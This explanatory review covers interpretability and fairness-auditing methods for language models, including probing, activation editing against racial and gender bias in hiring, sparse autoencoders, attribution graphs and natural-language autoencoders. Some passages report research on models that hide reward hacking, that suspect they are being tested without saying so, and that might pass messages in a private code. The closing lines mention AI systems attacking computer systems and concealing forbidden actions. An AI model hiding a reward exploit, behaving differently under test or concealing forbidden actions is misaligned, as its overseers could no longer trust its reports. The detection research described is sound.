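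Weerts and colleagues report that defenders of counterfactual tests reply that an auditor using them must state exactly which cause they mean. The cause can be narrow, such as the direct effect of a name, or broad, such as the consequences of segregated schooling. Wu and Xiao did this by changing only the proxy values and keeping the medical ones. If the hidden group had also affected patients' health, an auditor could have answered a broader question by letting the medical values change too, though neither choice is correct for every purpose.

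This reply works well for claims about what a model responds to, but less well for the further claim that the model discriminated by race. If the same sentence gets a lower rating in African American English, the dialect lowered the rating, whatever race is. Whether the model discriminated by race depends on how closely the dialect is tied to race, which running the model again can't determine. Courts often compare a claimant with a hypothetical person from another group anyway, and Weerts and colleagues do the same while acknowledging that the philosophical problems remain.

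## Information a model holds and information it uses

Replacing "Howard" with another college's name shows whether a model's output changes, but not whether the race that the college suggests caused the change. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look there for a link between race and the output.

### Training a probe

To test whether activations reveal an applicant's sex, a researcher can collect several thousand résumés from people whose sex is known, run the model on each, and save the activation at one layer, often at the last position. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict sex from these lists of numbers. The model itself does not change. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

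p(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to "female." If the probe classifies 95% of new résumés correctly, when guessing would get 50% right, the activations contain information about sex.

A probe's success at reading an applicant's sex from a model's activations is little evidence that the model uses that information in its decisions. The probe is a separate program, and the model's later layers may ignore what it reads. Some success is also expected, because a model that can repeat a résumé word for word must keep the name somewhere, and the name usually indicates the applicant's sex. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve everything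 in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to tell how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, which it kept in all sentences. A probe can learn these meaningless labels only by memorizing them word by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

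selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% of the real labels right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy.

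*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents comparison with a probe trained on random labels as the way to judge a probe's accuracy. For a probe that predicts sex from résumés, a similar control would assign each first name to one of two groups at random. But even a probe that does much better on the real labels than on the random ones shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

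### Removing a property and running the model again

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction the probe found from all the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of the words correctly when they were not hidden in the input.

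Deleting part of an activation can do damage whatever that part contains, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. These are four of their six properties, with all figures in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
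| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random dimensions lowered it by fewer than 5, so BERT was using that information. The start of a phrase was also easy to read from the activations, but removing it did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

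Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal (0.09). Six properties are too few for a precise estimate, but the phrase result alone shows that a model can hold information without using it at that point.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Later researchers often skip the probe and calculate a direction from averages. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses this approach to study hiring decisions. Its method, affine concept editing, has four steps at each layer.

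First, they run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations for each group. Call these averages r₁ and r₂. Second, they subtract one from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation σ so that the most variable numbers do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ  and  u = d / |d|

The result u is the race direction. Third, they find the midpoint between the two groups along it:

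b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

Fourth, whenever the model processes a new text, they move each activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This example uses activations of only two numbers and leaves out the division by σ. If the group averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 6.2 and 1.2 along this direction, and their midpoint is 3.7. A new activation of (6, 2) lies at 5.2, so the edit moves it back by 1.5 to the midpoint, which gives (5.1, 0.8). The edit moves every activation to this midpoint along the race direction and leaves whatever is at right angles to that direction unchanged.

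Setting the value to 0 would also erase the difference between the groups. But in this example 0 lies below both averages, so later layers would receive unusual activations. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the value to 0 could leave the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

They edited race and gender together, at every position in every layer. The directions came from short scenarios about hiring, lending and similar decisions that an earlier study had generated with a language model. They then tested the method on real résumés.

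### Company details that brought out a gap

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology workers and varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. Each model decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

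With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gaps in the open models were under 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

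Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and reached 15 points for single combinations of model, company and instruction.

All these gaps favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's page included phrases about welcoming "people from all backgrounds," which might have encouraged this, but deleting the passages on diversity left gaps of similar size. The gaps also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. Karvonen and Marks do not establish why the models favored these candidates. Their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so the size of the gaps may differ in a real hiring process.

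Editing the activations reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The test excluded the commercial models because outsiders can't change their activations. To measure the edit's side effects, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They also compared the share of candidates each model selected for an interview before and after the edit. The interview rates below come from prompts with company details, and all figures are in percent.

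| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the less favored group would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made that model's decisions more lenient for everyone.

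### Why the college test is evidence of use

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added one line to each résumé: "Active Member, [College Name] Alumni Tech Network." The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta. Karvonen and Marks consider the colleges broadly comparable in academic standing. With Meta's details in the prompt, the open models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

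Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that this result alone has the same weakness as any swap of colleges. They consider the effect of the edit their strongest evidence that race was involved.

Moving the activations for résumés with "Howard" and "Georgetown" to the midpoint of the race direction nearly eliminated the gap. If the model had favored Howard only for its reputation in technology, the résumés would have differed mainly in whatever part of the activations represents reputation. The move should then have left most of that difference, and most of the gap, in place. The direction came from scenarios that signaled race through names and was not fitted to these colleges. The simplest explanation is that the college's name shifted the activations along the race direction and that later layers used this shift in the decision. A probe could have detected the shift but not its effect on the decision.

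The result has other possible explanations. What the researchers call the "race direction" is a difference between averages, so it includes any other differences in how the model processed the two sets of scenarios. It may therefore carry other associations of the names as well as race. The edit also covered gender, and Morehouse is a men's college, so part of the change in that comparison could come from gender.

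The edit may also have made the model generally less sensitive to differences between candidates. A model that accepts nearly everyone, for example, can show only a small gap between groups. MMLU scores changed little, which is evidence against serious damage, but MMLU contains no résumés. It would help to move the activations the same distance along random directions, which should not change the college gap. It would also help to change something relevant to the job, such as years of experience, and confirm that it affects the model's decisions as much as it did before the edit.

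### A race representation that did not carry over

Karvonen and Marks chose invented scenarios partly because an earlier study had found that such edits did not transfer well. That study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), had two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, decide on university and job applicants. Each profile gave a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's race. In one test, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

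Instead of subtracting averages, Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace, a set of many directions, to behave like race. They took the activations of two applicants, s and t, and replaced the part of t's activation inside the subspace with the same part of s's:

h′ = hₜ − P hₜ + P hₛ

Here P picks out the part of an activation that lies in the subspace. Training adjusted the subspace to make the model's answer for t match the answer it would have given if t had s's name. For Gemma, the answers matched in up to 85% of cases. The subspace had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the full activation.

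To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They scored bias from 0 to 50 by how much decisions varied across four races for the same qualifications, with 0 meaning no variation. In Gemma, the score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. In LLaMA, the method reduced bias for admissions but not for hiring.

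They then took a subspace trained on Gemma's admissions decisions and applied it in three new settings.

| New setting | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

Only the transfer to hiring was a clear success. With the bulleted list, the edited model accepted no more than about 5% of any group, so acceptance rates could differ little between groups. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation over a batch of applicants reduced the bias just as well, so the race subspace had no special role. Stating race had also reversed the bias. Gemma had favored White names, but it accepted 19% of applicants described as White and at least 57% of every other group.

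Several differences might explain why Karvonen and Marks got better results. Their models were 4 to 13 times as large, and they edited every position and layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only the last position at one layer. A 500-dimensional subspace trained on one prompt format may also pick up details of that format, which a single average difference is more likely to miss. Neither study tests these explanations separately. An auditor who edits a model should therefore test the edit on the exact prompts the employer uses.

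### Later tests of the gaps

Studies from 2026 give clearer support for the direction of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found than for their size. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or later. None significantly favored White names, and the largest gap in favor of Black names was 3 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. The prompts gave the employer's name and location but didn't describe its culture, which may be one reason the gaps were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found.

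*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found effects in the same direction in a broader test of 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models tested before and after this training, the training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disability penalty.

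The training also changed the activations. In the final layer of Olmo-3-32B, the contribution of race and gender shifted toward hiring, and the contribution of disability shifted away from it. These shifts match the decisions, but an edit that changes the decisions is stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) adapted Karvonen and Marks' hiring task for Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. To calculate an "expertise" direction, they took the average activation for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." Pushing the activations along this direction changed the decisions. Gemma-2 2B normally hired 49.6% of candidates, but it hired 74.6% after a push toward expertise and 24.8% after a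 push the other way.

The candidates' positions along the expertise direction varied with race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Fuentes and Mueller call this a latent bias that tests of outputs can miss. But artificially pushing activations far along the direction shows only that it can affect a decision. The natural differences between groups may be too small to change a decision, or other parts of the activation may cancel them out. In Llama-3 8B, the rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than the accepted ones, so that model's decisions must have depended heavily on something else. The differences might still show up in decisions with other prompts, just as adding Meta's company details revealed gaps that did not appear with the short prompts.

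### What an edit can miss

Someone has to name an attribute before calculating a direction for it. Karvonen and Marks covered two races and two genders, and their edit was not designed to affect the disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found. An auditor who never thinks of disability will not collect the texts needed to calculate a direction for it.

Information about a named attribute can survive an edit meant to remove it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation records a fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model's later layers use the first number, its performance collapses even though y is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the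 model did not need y.

Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe almost always regained the old one's accuracy. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting directions until a probe did no better than chance, or until 100 were gone, reduced performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 4%. This removal works only against linear probes, and the activations may still hold the information in a form that a more complex network could read.

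Karvonen and Marks' edit likewise changes one direction per attribute at each layer. The gaps that remained after the edit were small, which shows that any other traces of race had little effect in the prompts they tested. Those traces might matter more in other prompts, such as ones that include dialect. In Törnberg's experiments, models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable but writers of African American English as much less hireable. A single race direction with a fixed effect on hiring could not produce both results, so an edit based on names might not remove the lower ratings for dialect.

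Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, also found that recognizing a group and stereotyping it are partly separate processes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Gemma-2 9B, then switched off selected ones. This weakened the model's links between occupations and race or gender, but the model could still tell which group a name suggested. So if a probe still detects race after an edit, the edit may still have reduced bias. For links between occupations and education, however, one way of choosing the features made the bias worse.

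Finally, an edit that closes a gap does not identify the words that caused the gap. Karvonen and Marks changed the activations at every position, so their edit covered the name, the pronouns, the college and any other clue at once. If Emily Carter's result improved after an edit for gender, she would have evidence that the model had used her gender, but she would not know whether the model had inferred it from "Emily," from "women's" or from both. An auditor could find out by changing those words separately and together, or could try to trace each word's effect on the decision through the model's layers.

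## How much of a model's internal computation can be read

Tracing the word "women's" from Emily Carter's résumé to her rejection requires units that keep a recognizable meaning from one layer to the next. The raw numbers in an activation have no labels, and a direction calculated from group averages can be labeled only with an attribute that someone chose beforehand. Many researchers have therefore tried to split activations into small parts that people can interpret.

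### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network, are the obvious parts of a model to try to read. Each neuron computes a single number from the activation that enters the network. This number multiplies a fixed list of numbers specific to that neuron, and the result is added to the network's output. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the texts for which its number is largest and look for what they have in common.

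Researchers have often found no clear meaning in individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The essay also describes two attempts from 2023 to measure the problem in language models. In one, a rater scored neurons from 0 to 14 for how well a hypothesis explained them, and the median neuron got 0. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

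The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to label is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Suppose a layer has two neurons for three concepts. It can represent the concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single concept describes it.

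A later layer can still tell the concepts apart by measuring how far the activation lies along each direction. It gets 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two, and it can ignore negative values. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When the first two do, the value for each drops from 1 to 0.5.

### Splitting an activation into features and an error

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a separate network that researchers train on a large number of activations from one layer. It turns each activation h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them 0, and then rebuilds h from that list:

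aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

h = Σ aᵢ · dᵢ + c + error

Each i is a feature, aᵢ is how active it is, and dᵢ is its direction in the space of activations. Training sets the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. It minimizes the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, and this penalty keeps most features at 0. For the activation at "club" on Emily Carter's résumé, the result might be

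h = 3.1 × "women's organizations" + 2.4 × "board games" + 0.9 × "leadership roles" + c + error

The numbers and labels in this example are invented. In practice, people or language models label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) points out that this method shows when a feature is active but not how it affects the output.

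A sparse autoencoder's error is the part of the activation that its features do not capture. The activation fully determines this error, but the relation between them need not be simple. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear formula, which takes weighted sums of the activation's numbers, could predict about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size.

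The part of the error that the formula could not predict contained fewer concepts the autoencoder had yet to learn, so a larger autoencoder may not recover it. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones. Information about an applicant's sex could be in either part of the error, so an auditor can't conclude that the activation contains nothing about women just because none of the active features concerns them.

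### How an attribution graph is built

A list of features at one layer doesn't show how they lead to an output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic connected features across layers in a diagram called an attribution graph.

They first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. Each feature in the replacement reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the output at that layer and all later ones:

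ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a(k) contains the feature activations at layer k, W(k→ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the output of the original feed-forward network at layer ℓ. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million.

With its largest replacement in place, the 18-layer model kept the same most likely next token on only 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

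The copy gives a different answer too often to explain the original's answers, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each feed-forward output and its imitation, and add that difference to the copy as an "error node." They also fix the copy's attention weights, and the factors that rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

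Holding these parts fixed makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of feature s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin." There was also a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. Suppose the feature for saying "Austin" receives 1.2 from the Texas features, 0.7 from the capital features, 0.3 directly from Dallas and 0.2 from error nodes. Its input is 2.4, and half of that came through Texas. (These numbers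 are invented.)

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes those with little influence on the output. The reduced graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behavior. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram.

The graph describes the corrected copy, so the last step is to test its predictions on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento." Their procedure guarantees some of the agreement between features in earlier layers, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

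An auditor could run the same test on a model that screens résumés. If the graph showed a path from "women's" through features about women to "reject," replacing those features with ones about men should raise the probability of an interview.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model did. Researchers who want to show that a mechanism exists can choose prompts on which the method works, but an auditor who has to explain why an applicant was rejected must use that applicant's résumé.

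Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. They have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them. If the influence of "women's" passes through an error node, the trace ends there. When a graph has large error nodes on the way to "reject", readers can at least see that part of the path is missing.

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph includes the information that attention moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions, so it omits an input's influence on attention. When Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group," it answered correctly, but the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended.

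The same thing could happen in hiring. Suppose the word "women's" in an application signals that the applicant is a woman and makes the model attend less to "eight years of experience." The graph would show that her experience contributed little, but it would have no connection from "women's" to explain why. A reader might conclude that the model rejected her for lack of experience.

Later work at Anthropic recovered part of this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues split up the score from which a head computes its attention weight. The score depends on the activations at two positions, the one that receives information and the one that supplies it. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

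score(i, j) = Σ a(s) · a(t) · m(s, t) + terms that involve errors, summed over features s at position i and t at position j

The head's weights determine the number m(s, t). A large negative term for "female applicant" and "work experience" would reveal the influence missing from the first graph. But with about a hundred active features at each position, every head has around 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights also makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores, so the weight on "eight years" can fall because another phrase scored higher.

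### Whether SHAP scores find the features that matter

Suppressing features one by one takes many runs of the model, so it would help if attribution scores could identify the important ones. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether they can on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer, and positive and negative sentences from movie reviews.

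A linear probe trained to predict a review's sentiment from the features at its last token got 76.1% of the reviews right, and a small neural network trained on the same task got 73.5%. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient method then scored how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction.

To measure each feature's real effect, the researchers increased its activity inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful." They tested 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the size of the effects, and with the effects when their signs were included.

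| Scores | Size of effect | Effect with its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural probe, gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the values of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant. SHAP therefore indicated only weakly which features mattered, and did not reliably indicate whether they made the output more positive or more negative. For the neural probe, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

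These scores were averages over many reviews, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each sentence's own SHAP scores with the effects of switching features off in that sentence. For features active in the sentence, its own scores predicted the direction of the effects better than the averages did, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes. The sentence's own scores were no better than the averages at predicting the size of the effects.

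The researchers also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, a feature whose activity had changed got a higher SHAP score than an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. It would be hard to use a method with this weakness to explain a rejection caused by something missing, such as a job title.

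Xie and Al-Moubayed acknowledge that they tested one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, and that 116 features are too few to rule out modest correlations. When they repeated the test with random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction across all the samples.

The design leaves another explanation open, because the scores explain the probes while the effects come from GPT-2 itself, and a probe may use features that GPT-2 ignores. SHAP could therefore describe both probes perfectly and still do badly on this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, because people usually want to explain the model. The result is a good reason not to treat scores for a probe as explanations of the model, but it is weaker evidence about SHAP applied directly to the model's output.

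### Translating activations into words

Features and graphs take practice to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English.

The method uses two further language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer takes in a single activation in place of a token and writes a description. The reconstructor takes in only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If the result is close to the original, the description must have conveyed much of what the activation contained. The researchers measure this as

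fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A fraction of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The two models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, first train on summaries of texts, which brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then train together, with the verbalizer writing descriptions and getting a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. After this training, the fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the three Claude models studied.

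The reward does not depend on whether the description is true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a code that only they can use. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

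Five tests with known answers checked whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. This information included a user's gender or occupation, which the user had not stated but the model could infer from context. Results improved during training on all five tests, but sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole original text would probably have done well on every test, so the tests don't show that reading activations works better than reading the input.

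The researchers report that the descriptions also contain false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. An auditor can't check a claim such as "the model considers this applicant unqualified" against the résumé, as they could with "the résumé lists a women's college."

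Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly checked claims about what a model has inferred. They tested whether descriptions could reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it never wrote this. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. For 10 of 16 real tests, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of these 10 the model had never voiced any suspicion. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same.

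An auditor could check descriptions of gender similarly by changing the names and clubs on many résumés and seeing whether the descriptions change from "woman" to "man." But in one of the 16 tests, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, so a description that doesn't mention gender is weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred it.

The choice of layer can have the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that developers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Without access to the training data, AI agents could discover the model's motive by reading descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model. Agents with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do this. Descriptions of activations from two thirds of the way through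 the model mentioned some of its individual habits but not the motive behind them.

The computation required also limits how much an auditor can read. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer's activations for a 300-token résumé would take about 150,000 tokens. Training the method for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### From an inferred gender to a decision

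Suppose the description of an activation near the end of Emily Carter's résumé includes "female applicant, member of a women's chess club." The detail "female applicant" might be false, though the club makes it plausible, or it might be the verbalizer's own inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer, itself a language model, could infer more than the activation contains. If the activation recorded only a women's chess club, the verbalizer could add "female applicant" from its general knowledge, and the description would read the same as if the activation had recorded both.

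Even a correct description may mention information that later layers do not use, a weakness it shares with a successful probe. The training reward makes this more likely, because descriptions earn it for including anything that helps rebuild the activation, even information with no effect on the output.

The reconstructor offers a way to test for an effect. A researcher changes "female" to "male" in the description, has the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and calls the difference between them Δ. The model then runs again with its original activation h shifted in that direction:

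h′ = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the size of the shift. If the shift raises the probability of an interview, and shifts of the same size in random directions do not, gender can probably affect the decision at that point.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token made odd answers much more common, and random shifts had less effect. The edit did not specify which number to write, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the researchers could not reliably reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

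A failed edit would prove little. In another experiment, the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit," and the researchers edited the description to make the line rhyme with "mouse" instead. This worked only about half the time, possibly because the plan mattered more at another layer, the plan was spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction was imprecise. If α is large, a successful edit shows what could change a decision but not what caused it, as with the "expertise" direction of Fuentes and Mueller.

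The clearest practical success concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began and suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker. In one case, the word "vodka" looked like the cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne."

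References to Russian could also have reflected a plan to answer in Russian, so the descriptions alone did not establish the cause. But they led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and the researchers found some that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. An auditor can use descriptions in the same way. If they keep mentioning an applicant's sex or nationality, the auditor can change the suspected cues in the input and test whether the decision changes.

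### What interpretability teams now aim for

The two best-known teams in this field have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on December 1, 2025, that it had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability." This means choosing problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

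Anthropic's team followed a year later. For most of its history, the team mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

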